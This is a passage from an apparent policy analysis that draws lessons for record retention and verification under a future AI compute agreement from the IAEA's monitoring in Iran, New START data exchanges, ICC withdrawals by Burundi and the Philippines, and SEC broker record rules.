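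Grossi called the remaining chance of reconstructing the agency's knowledge "very, very small". By the September report more than twelve weeks had passed, at least three times the gap the IAEA had said it could tolerate. According to the report, if Iran returned to the JCPOA, it would have to hand over all its records for the period without cameras. Inspectors would have to check those records, apply extra measures, and establish whether the sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and accurate. Even if everything went well, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in reconciling Iran's declared stock of centrifuges and heavy water with the position before February 2021.

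In May 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, about heavy water, and about uranium ore concentrate (the raw material for enrichment), and that it could not restore that knowledge. The first bombs fell on Iran's nuclear sites two weeks later, so the war did not cause the loss.

### After the strikes

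Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the attacks hit a building at the Tehran centre where Iran made and tested advanced rotors, destroyed two buildings at Karaj and struck a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. Three years earlier, inspectors had sealed cameras and recordings in storage at the Tehran centre and at workshops in Isfahan. Unless someone had moved the recordings, the strikes may have destroyed some of them. When the only copy of a record is kept in the inspected state, it can be lost in an attack on that state as well as through its government's actions.

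The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and Iran stopped sending accounting reports on its nuclear material. The IAEA replied that no state can suspend its NPT safeguards agreement. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). In the following months inspectors could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station.

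The agency had now lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium itself. It says that this loss "needs to be addressed with the utmost urgency", whereas it says that it can never restore continuity of knowledge over the centrifuges. The difference is probably that inspectors who find the uranium containers can still weigh and analyse the contents. They also have a starting figure. On the eve of the war the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms, of which its inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms.

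The agency already had that figure in its files in Vienna when the bombing began, so neither the strikes nor the Iranian law could remove it. Diplomats still use it as the baseline for any future inspection. No equivalent figure exists for centrifuges. The agency acknowledged in its June 2026 report that it cannot provide any information on how many Iran has or whether it is still making them.

The problem is worse for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the attacks started. They have never seen it, so the IAEA has no earlier knowledge of the plant to maintain. The agency does not know exactly where it is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

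On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any action there, voted against (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In a report of 13 November the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, and proposed "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). That statement concerns what the agency can check and is not a finding that Iran is building a weapon, which Iran denies wanting.

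JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran has told the IAEA that inspections cannot resume until the United States lifts its military threat. Iran's mission in Vienna wrote in November that normal safeguards "cannot and will not resume under abnormal circumstances", quoted in Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Iran's argument has some force for the bombed sites, where access may be dangerous, but it is harder to see why that would prevent Iran from sending written reports on its nuclear material.

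### A bargaining asset or a record saved

Analysts disagreed about the arrangement while it was still in place. In Michigan Public's *Iran Agrees To Let Inspectors Install New Memory Cards*, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, compared it to a Ponzi scheme. He argued that the September deal kept up the idea that the IAEA would have access to its monitoring equipment, when Iran could revive the crisis a few months later by threatening to delete the tapes unless it got sanctions relief.

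Iranian officials came close to confirming this. When an American interviewer asked Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the AEOI, whether destroying the recordings would also end transparency, he answered that the problem was easy to solve: "Come back to the JCPOA". Gharibabadi described the May extension as an "extra opportunity" that Iran was giving the negotiators. In September 2021, the offer to service the cameras spared Iran a formal censure by the IAEA's board. A European official told Davenport that a censure would have been almost certain without the deal.

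Grossi defended the arrangement by arguing that without it his inspectors would have been "flying blind", because the Iranian law was going to take effect on 23 February 2021 whatever the IAEA did. Two days after signing, he conceded that Iran could destroy the data, but said that if the talks failed there would be no confidence left in any case. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group and Barbara Slavin of the Atlantic Council also welcomed the September deal, mainly because it kept the talks on restoring the JCPOA going. Officials in Europe and the United States had a practical reason to welcome it too, since they expected that a restored JCPOA would not work unless the IAEA could reconstruct what had happened while its access was restricted.

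The understanding produced more than fifteen months of recordings that would probably not exist otherwise, though with a gap at Karaj. Iran does not appear to have carried out its threat to erase them, and in September 2022 the IAEA still listed them as under seal. Iran could use that threat only while the recordings existed, so it had a reason to keep them as well as a reason to withhold them. But the talks never restored the JCPOA, which was the condition for releasing the recordings, so the recordings gave the IAEA no assurance. They also became much less valuable to both sides once the cameras had been off for more than a few weeks, because even a full handover would not have covered the later period.

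For an AI agreement, the case shows that it matters who holds a record as well as who makes it. The logs that North Korea handed over in 2008 were open to doubt because North Korea had written them. The recordings in Iran came from the IAEA's own equipment, so Iran could not have written them to suit its account, but it was able to keep them from the agency because it held them. If a verifier installed a monitoring device in a data centre and the device's memory stayed in the building, the verifier would depend just as much on the host for access to the recordings.

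The release condition mattered as much as the location of the recordings. Iran's promise to hand them over depended on a US decision about sanctions, so Iran could withhold them for years without breaking the understanding. An AI agreement could make notice of withdrawal trigger the release of the sealed data, or require an escrow copy abroad from the start. The parties would have to settle this while relations were good. The February 2021 understanding let Iran keep every recording on its own soil, and the Iranian parliament still voted 221 to 6 to review a report that called the understanding a "clear violation" of the law. Grossi was unlikely to get a copy out of the country that week.

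## US–Russian nuclear treaties: each side holds a copy of the other's inventory

Iran kept the only copy of the IAEA's recordings on its own soil. By contrast, under two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia regularly sent each other lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers and their locations. When Russia stopped taking part in the second treaty in 2023, the United States already held twelve years of Russian data from that treaty alone, which Russia could not take back.

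The first treaty, START I, was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. New START followed fourteen months later, in February 2011, and expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in service. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) contains the limits and the main rules on data.

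### How the exchange worked

Both treaties relied on a large database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons they limited, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). Each side updated its part every six months. Under New START, each update also gave the number of warheads on the missiles at each base, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

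Between updates, the two governments notified each other of individual changes. The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) lists START I notification types numbered up to 153, including the start of work on a new silo, the arrival of a missile after a journey and the accidental loss of a weapon. New START covered each missile from when it first left its factory, and a state could remove it from the count only by agreed procedures. Each side could therefore keep a running total of the other's missiles, which the IAEA could not do for Iran's centrifuges after 2021.

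From February 2011 to early 2021, the two countries exchanged 21,727 notifications and carried out 328 on-site inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That is about six notifications a day, a large but manageable volume. For example, each side had to notify the other when a bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country, the Arms Control Association reported in 2011.

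New START also required each missile and bomber to have a unique identifier, a kind of serial number. START I required this only for missiles on mobile launchers. If a treaty counts only totals, a state can report an old missile as destroyed, hide it, and build a replacement without changing the reported total. With identifiers, an inspector who found the hidden missile could tell from its number that the state had reported it destroyed.

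Each country could check the data through up to 18 inspections a year, with no more than ten at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile to examine. The hosts did not know which one would be chosen, so any false figure risked discovery.

Under START I, the United States and Russia also exchanged tapes of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. Each side needed to be able to play the other's tapes, so the treaty had notification types for requesting playback equipment, arranging training and spare parts, and reporting that a tape was incomplete or of poor quality. An AI verifier with ten-year-old logs in a company's proprietary format could also be unable to read them. New START limited the exchange to at most five launches a year for each side,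 and the two governments had to agree on the number annually.

### Why a copy abroad can replace a retention duty

New START's articles do not specify how long either country must keep its own records. Such a rule is hardly needed, because each country has a dated copy of the other's records. If Russia deleted its database for 2015, the American copy would still exist. If Russia edited the database, the two versions would differ, and the identifiers would show which missiles Russia had added or removed. Each country also has good reason to keep its copy safe, since it may need it as evidence.

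A copy held abroad also removes the bargaining power that Iran gained by holding the only recordings. Holding only a hash abroad would not, because a hash is useless once the owner has deleted the file.

A copy of a false declaration is still false, so the treaties needed inspections. The copy also covers only what the owner has already sent, so the owner must still keep its records for the period since the last update. Under START I, for example, a country could stop sending notifications in a crisis while it dispersed its mobile missiles and bombers. Afterwards it had to send updated data and all the notifications it had missed, which it could do only if it had kept its own logs in the meantime.

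The recipient might also alter its copy. If the two governments then produced different lists, outsiders would have to decide which one to believe. An AI agreement could prevent this by having each state digitally sign every register before sending it. Only the sender can produce the signature, but anyone can check it, and any later change by the recipient would make it invalid.

### The suspension of 2023 and the expiry of 2026

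Inspections stopped first. The two countries halted them at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and none took place after 1 April 2020. The United States was ready to resume in June 2022, but Russia refused an American inspection that August, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. Russia gave formal notice a week later and stopped sending data and notifications the same day. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks. The treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice but does not provide for suspension. The United States held that the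 suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by all its obligations. Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons.

On 30 March, after Russia confirmed that it would not send its next database, the United States withheld its own, though it published its totals in May. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications and telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It described these steps as countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that international law allows a state to take to bring another back into compliance. It continued to announce missile launches in advance under a separate 1988 agreement.

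| Type of information | Last supplied by Russia | Last supplied by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Full database | As of 1 September 2022 | As of 1 September 2022 |
| Notifications | February 2023 | May 2023 |
| Access for inspectors | Before April 2020 | Before April 2020 |
| Public totals | As of 1 September 2022 | As of 1 March 2023 |

Each government therefore had the other's initial database, 23 half-yearly updates and thousands of notifications. Russia's set was slightly more recent because the United States kept sending notifications for three months after Russia stopped.

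The records each side holds could settle questions about the years before 2023 but not about later ones. Russia's last update listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. In its report for 2024, the U.S. State Department said it had high confidence that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits. It also said that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times, but that without new data it lacked a baseline for judging this. It conceded that new data and inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the American suspicion rested on U.S. technical surveillance.

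An old copy of an inventory is a bigger problem during a suspension than after a withdrawal. Russia was still bound by the limits during its suspension, at least in the American view, so the years missing from the copy mattered. After a state lawfully leaves an agreement, the other parties need to check only the period before its exit, and an inventory from its last weeks of membership covers nearly all of that period.

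In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. On 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under it, as quoted in IANS's *Nuclear arms control pact ends today, Russia signals freedom to act*. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told reporters in November that there were no grounds for saying formal talks would begin, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

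### What the holder may do with its copy

New START's articles do not require either country to return or destroy the other's data when the treaty ends. They restrict publication but not a government's own use of the data. Either side could publish the other's overall totals but needed agreement in the treaty's joint commission to publish anything more detailed. Identifiers, coordinates and site plans had to stay secret unless the commission decided otherwise.

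START I was more open. It kept coordinates and identifiers secret but let each side publish most other notifications, including the half-yearly database, after three months. Third countries and researchers could then hold copies too, which would make it harder for either government to alter its own copy unnoticed.

It is unclear whether the duty of secrecy under New START survived the treaty. Read literally, the Russian statement ended it along with everything else. But one could argue under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention that each country handed over its data on the understanding that the other would keep it secret, and that this legal situation outlasts the treaty. In practice, the joint commission can no longer give permission to release the data, because the treaty that created it has expired.

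An AI agreement with many members would need a clearer rule on who may see inventories. If one member held a copy of another's chip inventory but could not show it to the rest, it could not prove its case to them. The agreement could keep inventories out of public view but let the verifier show relevant entries to all parties in a dispute, including after a state has left.

### A register of AI chips

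A chip inventory could work the same way. The state would record each chip's serial number, model, owner and site when the chip left the factory or crossed the border. It would send the verifier the full register every few months and report new chips, transfers, breakdowns and destruction as they happened.

New START covered a few hundred missiles and bombers on each side, while a single large data centre can hold 100,000 chips that often fail and need replacing. Nobody could write a diplomatic note for each chip, so the operators' inventory software would have to produce the reports. Most chips also belong to private companies, which would not want competitors to learn how much computing power they have.

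A draft AI treaty would require states to move any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip released in 2022) to declared sites, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were present. The draft is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. States would make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of smaller quantities. The drafters considered but rejected registering every chip, because they expect few unaccounted-for chips to remain once states have catalogued the large groups. They add that whistleblowers would help to find new ones.

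That may be enough while a treaty is in force and inspectors can return. It is a weaker basis for checks after a country leaves, because nobody can notice that a chip has disappeared if it was never listed. The notes to the draft also mention that a country could join, build up its own chip industry under the treaty, and then withdraw. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore recommends tighter limits on sales of chip-making equipment than on sales of chips. Such a country could also make chips that appear in no foreign manufacturer's sales records, so the copy of its register might be the only list of them held abroad.

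### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. They could arrive at a site with their copy of the register, choose serial numbers at random, and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 10% are missing, a sample of 30 gives the same chance.

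The method works only if the operator cannot predict the sample. Inspectors would also have to open some of the servers and read the labels, because a server's software could report a serial number for a chip that is not there. The sample tests only chips on the register, so to find unlisted chips, inspectors would have to search the site and compare the register with manufacturers' sales records.

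Chips that allow secure remote monitoring could eventually do some of this work, but the notes on If Anyone Builds It estimate that they would take two to five years to develop. Until then, according to the notes, the only workable options are to gather chips at declared sites or destroy them.

### A shortfall that appears after exit

Suppose a state sends the verifier its chip register on 1 March, then gives notice that it will leave the agreement on 30 September. Between those dates, it reports buying 1,500 chips for site A, moving 800 from site B to site C, and destroying 500 at site B.

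A year later, the remaining parties accuse the state of having diverted chips to a secret data centre while it was still a member. It denies this and publishes what it says is its register for 30 September.

| Site | Register of 1 March | Reported changes | Expected on 30 September | State's later account | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | +1,500 | 13,500 | 13,500 | 0 |
| B | 6,000 | −1,300 | 4,700 | 2,300 | −2,400 |
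| C | 2,000 | +800 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Total | 20,000 | +1,000 | 21,000 | 18,600 | −2,400 |

The state may have replaced its original files with ones that match the account it has just published. The verifier's copy still lists the serial numbers of the 4,700 chips that should have been at site B. Either 2,400 of them left the site unreported before the exit, which would be a breach, or the published account is false.

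The gap does not prove that the state trained a forbidden model. The chips might have broken down, and careless staff might have thrown them away without reporting it. But at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 2,400 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 121 days. The notes on If Anyone Builds It assume a speed about two and a half times as high for an H100, which would cut the time to 49 days.

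If the state published nothing, the verifier would have no second list to compare with the first. It could still watch for the 21,000 serial numbers. A chip listed at site B might turn up in a repair request to its manufacturer, in a second-hand sale abroad, or in a photograph taken by an engineer who has left the country. The verifier would then have to show that the chip moved before 30 September, because the state was free to move it afterwards. A physical count in the last days of membership would make this much easier.

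### What an inventory leaves out

A register can balance even if the state broke the agreement, because it does not record what the chips were used for. In the example, the 13,500 chips at site A could have completed a forbidden run in three weeks without leaving the site, even at the slower of the two speeds.

Only usage logs could reveal such a run, but it is harder to keep copies of them abroad. A detailed log can show a rival which projects a company is pursuing and how much computing each one uses, while a serial number reveals little about the company's work. A state willing to send a copy of its chip register might therefore still refuse to send its logs.

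## The International Criminal Court: cooperation owed after withdrawal

North Korea's safeguards agreement applied only while the country belonged to the NPT. The Rome Statute, by contrast, has a survival clause, and judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have ruled on its effect for Burundi, which left in 2017, and the Philippines, which left in 2019. They were the first states to leave the Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. In both cases the Court's prosecutor was already looking into killings linked to the government.

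### The duties in Article 127

A member can leave the Rome Statute by writing to the UN secretary-general. Its exit takes effect one year after the letter arrives, unless the letter names a later date. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) quotes Article 127 in full. Under that article, the state must still meet any obligations that arose while it was a member, including unpaid contributions. It must also cooperate with investigations and proceedings that began before its exit took effect, if it had a duty to cooperate with them. Its exit does not affect the Court's continued consideration of "any matter which was already under consideration" before that date.

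This goes further than the default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, which does not mention cooperation or pending inquiries. Cooperation includes help with evidence, under several articles of the ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 54(3)(f) | The prosecutor may take measures to preserve evidence, or ask others to take them |
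| 56 | Judges may order steps to collect or preserve evidence that may not be available later |
| 70(1)(c) | Anyone who intentionally destroys or tampers with evidence commits an offence that the Court can punish |
| 86 | Members must cooperate fully with the Court's investigations and prosecutions |
| 87(7) | If a member refuses a request, judges may record the failure and refer it to the assembly of member states, or to the UN Security Council if the Council referred the case |
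| 93(1)(i) and (j) | On request, members must provide records, including official ones, and preserve evidence |

None of these articles requires a police force to keep its files for a set number of years. The duty to preserve a particular file starts when the Court asks for it, so a government could destroy the file beforehand without breaking that duty. The Enron scandal exposed a similar gap in American law.

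### Burundi: authorisation two days before exit

Burundi fell into turmoil in April 2015. A year later Fatou Bensouda, then the ICC's prosecutor, opened a preliminary examination, an initial study of whether reported crimes justify a formal investigation. She didn't need a judge's permission for this, but to open an investigation on her own initiative she needed authorisation from a panel of judges called a Pre-Trial Chamber. Burundi gave notice of withdrawal in October 2016.

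According to the ICC (2017), Bensouda asked the judges on 5 September 2017 to authorise an investigation, seven weeks before Burundi left the Court. She applied under seal to protect the investigation and the lives of victims and possible witnesses. The judges authorised the investigation on 25 October, also under seal, and Burundi left two days later. The Court published the decision on 9 November. IOL's *ICC to probe politically motivated crimes in Burundi* reported that, in the meantime, Burundi's government had declared that the Court could no longer open investigations there.

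The judges held that Burundi must cooperate throughout the investigation and any resulting proceedings because they had acted before its withdrawal took effect, as Journalists for Justice explains. If they had acted three days later, the government could have argued that it owed no cooperation.

Keeping the investigation secret protected the witnesses, but secrecy is a poor way to protect records. For two weeks Burundi had a duty to cooperate with an investigation it did not know about, and a clerk destroying police files during that time would have had no reason to stop. A verifier of an AI agreement might also want to keep an inquiry secret, for instance to protect a whistleblower, but a data-centre operator that deletes its logs every 90 days will keep deleting them until someone tells it to stop.

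Burundi's government had been limiting or refusing entry to foreign observers and journalists since 2015. Karine Bonneau of the human rights federation FIDH, quoted in the Coalition for the ICC's *Civil society welcomes Burundi ICC investigation*, expected no cooperation from the government. In 2019 the government forced the UN human rights office in the country to close.

The evidence therefore came largely from people, many of them abroad. A UN commission of inquiry, which Burundi refused to admit, collected more than 500 testimonies in its first year, many from refugees in neighbouring countries. Victims also wrote directly to the prosecutor, and the judges relied partly on their accounts in authorising the investigation. The ICC says the investigation covers places in and outside Burundi.

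Refugees can describe killings they saw, but they usually cannot supply the orders behind them. No public source shows whether Burundi has kept the police and intelligence files that might contain such orders. As far as is publicly known, the investigation has not led to an arrest. If the judges found that Burundi had failed to cooperate, they could refer the matter to the assembly of member states, which Burundi has left.

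### The Philippines: is a preliminary examination enough?

ICC judges authorised an investigation in the Philippines two and a half years after the country left the court. It covered killings in the "war on drugs" that Rodrigo Duterte led as president, and earlier killings in Davao City, where he had been mayor. Philippine law enforcement agencies acknowledge 6,252 deaths, while ICC prosecutors put the number as high as 30,000, according to Interaksyon's *Duterte denies crimes against humanity charges at ICC trial* (2026).

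| Step | Burundi | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor opens preliminary examination | 25 April 2016 | 8 February 2018 |
| State gives notice | 27 October 2016 | 17 March 2018 |
| Prosecutor asks to investigate | 5 September 2017 | 24 May 2021 |
| Judges authorise investigation | 25 October 2017 | 15 September 2021 |
| Exit takes effect | 27 October 2017 | 17 March 2019 |

On 7 March 2025 ICC judges issued a warrant for Duterte's arrest. Philippine authorities arrested him four days later, according to Infokava's *Duterte trial opens in The Hague*. The ICC's judgment dates both the arrest and the surrender to 12 March, the day the Court took custody of him. His lawyers argued that the Court had lost the power to try him when the Philippines left. A Pre-Trial Chamber rejected this argument on 23 October 2025, and the Appeals Chamber upheld its decision on 22 April 2026.

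The appeal judges accepted part of the defence's case. They ruled that a state must normally be a member when the Court exercises its jurisdiction, not just when the crimes took place, because the right to leave would mean little if the Court could go on acting against a former member indefinitely. The judges in the Burundi case had taken a broader view in 2017, holding that withdrawal set no time limit on the Court's power over crimes from the membership period. The Appeals Chamber said the question there was different because the judges had authorised the investigation before Burundi left.

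The Court could therefore try Duterte only if his case fell under the exception in Article 127 for matters already under consideration. On 17 March 2019 all it had was a preliminary examination. The defence argued that this did not count, for three main reasons:

- The word "matter" must mean something more definite than a prosecutor's early inquiries. The French text of the Statute uses *affaires*, which the defence read more narrowly.
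- "The Court" in this phrase means the judges. The defence counted 52 places in the Court's official texts where the term does not include the prosecutor.
- The one-year notice period already prevents a state from escaping by leaving quickly. The prosecutor could have applied to the judges within that year and did not.

Four of the five appeal judges rejected these arguments. They pointed out that the Statute lists the prosecutor's office as an organ of the Court and requires the prosecutor to examine a situation before asking to investigate it. They treated the examination and the investigation as parts of one procedure. They also thought it would defeat the purpose of the Statute if a government could avoid its responsibilities by giving notice as soon as it learned of an examination. The Philippines gave notice 37 days after Bensouda announced her examination, and the Pre-Trial Chamber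 had found a direct link between the two.

The fifth judge, Lordkipanidze, held in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze* that a situation comes before the Court only when judges authorise an investigation. On that view, the decisive date was 15 September 2021, and the Court could not try Duterte. Nobody disputed the dates of the events, and the judges disagreed only about which event was decisive.

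Duterte's lawyer Nicholas Kaufman objected that the majority had failed to say when a preliminary examination becomes a matter before the Court. He told GMA News that an investigation might now open twenty years after a state has left. His objection has some force. The majority wanted states to have a clear timeline for leaving, but a preliminary examination has no deadline, and Bensouda's lasted more than three years. The judges relied on the facts of this case, including her public announcement and the procedural steps that followed. They did not say whether an unannounced examination, or one that had barely begun, would also count.

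The trial opened on 30 November 2026, and Duterte pleaded not guilty. The next day his lawyer argued that the ICC had supplanted the Philippine courts, according to CNA's *Duterte's lawyer tells ICC his case should be tossed out* (2026). A verdict is unlikely before 2028.

### What the Philippines still owed, and what it gave

The 2026 judgment settled whether the Court could try Duterte, but not whether the Philippines still had to hand over documents. Article 127 preserves the duty to cooperate in "criminal investigations and proceedings" that began before the exit, and this investigation began afterwards. Prosecutors could argue that the examination and the investigation were a single procedure, as the majority held, so the proceedings had already begun in 2018. The government could reply that the drafters used different words for the two duties because they meant different things.

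The government was never consistent about cooperation. In November 2021, under Duterte, it asked the prosecutor to defer to its own investigations while maintaining that the ICC had no jurisdiction. The prosecutor suspended his work, and judges did not let him resume until January 2023. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, also rejected the Court's jurisdiction. But when his government arrested Duterte in 2025, after the two political families had fallen out, Marcos said he was honouring the country's commitments to Interpol.

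The Pre-Trial Chamber had treated the arrest and the deferral request as signs that the Philippines still accepted the Court's role. The Appeals Chamber called this an error because the government had also denied that the Court had jurisdiction, but the error did not change the result. A state that hands over some records after leaving an AI agreement would not necessarily be admitting that it was required to.

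Some of the evidence came from inside the country without the government's help. At the opening of the trial, prosecutors cited Duterte's remark to a Senate hearing that he had a death squad, and showed footage of what they said was a triple murder at a Davao market in 2013. They plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses. In April 2019, two weeks after the withdrawal took effect, the Philippine Supreme Court ordered the government to give human rights lawyers its police files on drug-war killings. Independent courts, a free press and an active opposition made evidence far easier to find in the Philippines than in Burundi, although Burundi's duty to cooperate was legally clearer.

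Prosecutors also hold a dataset of about 32,000 records, whose origin the Court has kept confidential. The Daily Tribune's *ICC drops one alleged killing from Duterte case* (2026) describes a filing in which the defence complained that prosecutors had counted a fatal stabbing over a gambling dispute as a drug-related killing because the file called the suspect a drug pusher. The defence claimed that the dataset had hundreds or thousands of such entries. It also said that prosecutors had first offered it an analytical platform for searching the records, then proposed a spreadsheet instead. An accused state would face the same difficulty if a verifier drew conclusions from millions of log entries that the state could not search or test.

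### A duty triggered by an inquiry, or an automatic one

Under Article 127, a state's duties after it leaves depend on what the Court did beforehand. Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Venezuela and Chad have also given notice. Al-Haq and other groups have asked them to keep cooperating and to allow access to victims and witnesses. The Court opened investigations in Mali in 2013 and Venezuela in 2021, so the duty to cooperate with those investigations should survive. It had announced neither an investigation nor a preliminary examination in Burkina Faso or Niger by September 2025, when their governments said they were leaving. If that remains so when they leave, they will have no inquiry to cooperate with, even if their police files contain relevant evidence.

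The withdrawing state and the prosecutor therefore both have an incentive to hurry. According to the text in the Dutch Treaty Database, Venezuela declared its withdrawal effective immediately, even though it cited the article that imposes a one-year wait. The prosecutor had to get the Burundi decision before a fixed date.

Article 127 would be a poor model for an AI agreement, because evidence of a secret training run may surface late. Suppose a state leaves on 1 January 2036, and in February an engineer who has moved abroad reports that her company broke the cap in mid-2034. Under a rule copied from Article 127, the state could have lawfully deleted the logs on 2 January, because no inquiry was open when it left. If the agreement instead required members to keep every log for ten years from its creation, even after withdrawal, the state would have to keep the mid-2034 logs until mid-2044,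 whenever the engineer came forward.

If the duty to keep records began only when an inquiry was opened, a verifier might also open one into every state that gave notice of withdrawal, just to preserve its rights. Most of those states would be innocent, and being accused would give them a further reason to leave. An automatic duty applies equally to every member, so no state has to be accused.

The automatic duty costs more because operators would have to store logs that nobody will ever read. They would also keep sensitive commercial information for years after their government had left. A triggered duty covers only the records relevant to a particular suspicion. It is also easier to enforce, because the verifier learns of a refusal as soon as it asks for a file. Under an automatic duty, a state could delete logs without anyone noticing for years.

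The Appeals Chamber's concern about former members also applies here. A state that has left should not remain open to inspection indefinitely, and an automatic duty with no end date would come close to allowing that. A fixed retention period addresses much of this concern, because a departing state knows when its last obligation will expire.

An agreement could make the duty to keep records automatic but require a state to hand them over only if the verifier makes a specific request, backed by some evidence, before the retention period ends. The records would then still exist if the request came late in that period, and a state that nobody suspected would never have to show them.

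## Firms that leave a regulated market: securities records and AI documentation

For decades, American financial regulation has required stockbrokers to keep their records for a set number of years, even if they close or give up their licences. Article 127 of the Rome Statute, by contrast, sets no fixed period for which a departing state must keep its files. Newer AI laws in Europe and the United States set retention periods, but most barely address companies that leave.

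### What a departing broker must keep

The broker rule is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. It applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade shares and other securities for customers or for themselves. The full text is in *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

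The rule requires a firm to keep its daily lists of purchases and sales, its ledgers and its customers' account ledgers for at least six years. It must keep order slips, bank statements, internal audit papers and all messages about its business for at least three years. All these records must be easily accessible for the first two years. A few documents have other retention periods. For example, a firm must keep the papers that set the terms of a customer's account for six years after the account closes, and its articles of incorporation for as long as it or a successor exists.

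The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) explains that without the rule, the regulator could not tell whether a firm that chose to keep no records had obeyed the law. It attributes the longer retention periods to a budget that allows examiners to visit firms only occasionally. There were 3,298 registered broker-dealers in August 2025. A verifier with a few dozen inspectors for hundreds of data centres would be in a similar position.

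Paragraph (g) deals with exit. A firm that stops this kind of trading, or is no longer registered, must keep its existing records "for the remainder of the periods of time specified". Suppose a broker gives up its registration on 1 March 2026:

| Record | Date made | Minimum period | Earliest date the firm may destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry for a trade | 1 March 2024 | 6 years | 1 March 2030, four years after exit |
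| Email about the same trade | 1 March 2024 | 3 years | 1 March 2027, one year after exit |
| Ledger entry for one of the last trades | 27 February 2026 | 6 years | 27 February 2032, almost six years after exit |
| Email about an older trade | 1 February 2023 | 3 years | 1 February 2026, before exit |

The dates in the last column would be the same if the firm had stayed in business, so leaving early does not help a firm that wants to destroy evidence. The burden of keeping records also shrinks with time, because the firm makes no new trading records after it leaves, and almost all of the burden ends within six years.

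Paragraph (g) covers only the duty to retain records. The duty to produce them is in paragraph (j), which applies to brokers and dealers "subject to this section", and a former broker might argue that it no longer falls in that group. That argument hardly matters in the United States, because the SEC can subpoena documents from anyone in an investigation, licensed or not. A verifier under an AI agreement would have no such general power and would depend on the survival clause.

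### Advisers who close, and advisers abroad

Under a separate rule, Rule 204-2, investment advisers, who manage or advise on other people's money, must keep most records for five years from the end of the financial year in which they made the last entry, according to the eCFR text. If an adviser whose financial year ends in December made its last entry in March 2024, it must keep the record until the end of 2029.

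Before closing, an adviser must arrange for someone to store its records for the rest of the retention period, and it remains responsible for them. It must also write to the SEC with the exact address where they will be kept. The broker rule requires no such notice. An AI agreement could likewise require a departing state to name, before it leaves, the site and the official in charge of each set of logs.

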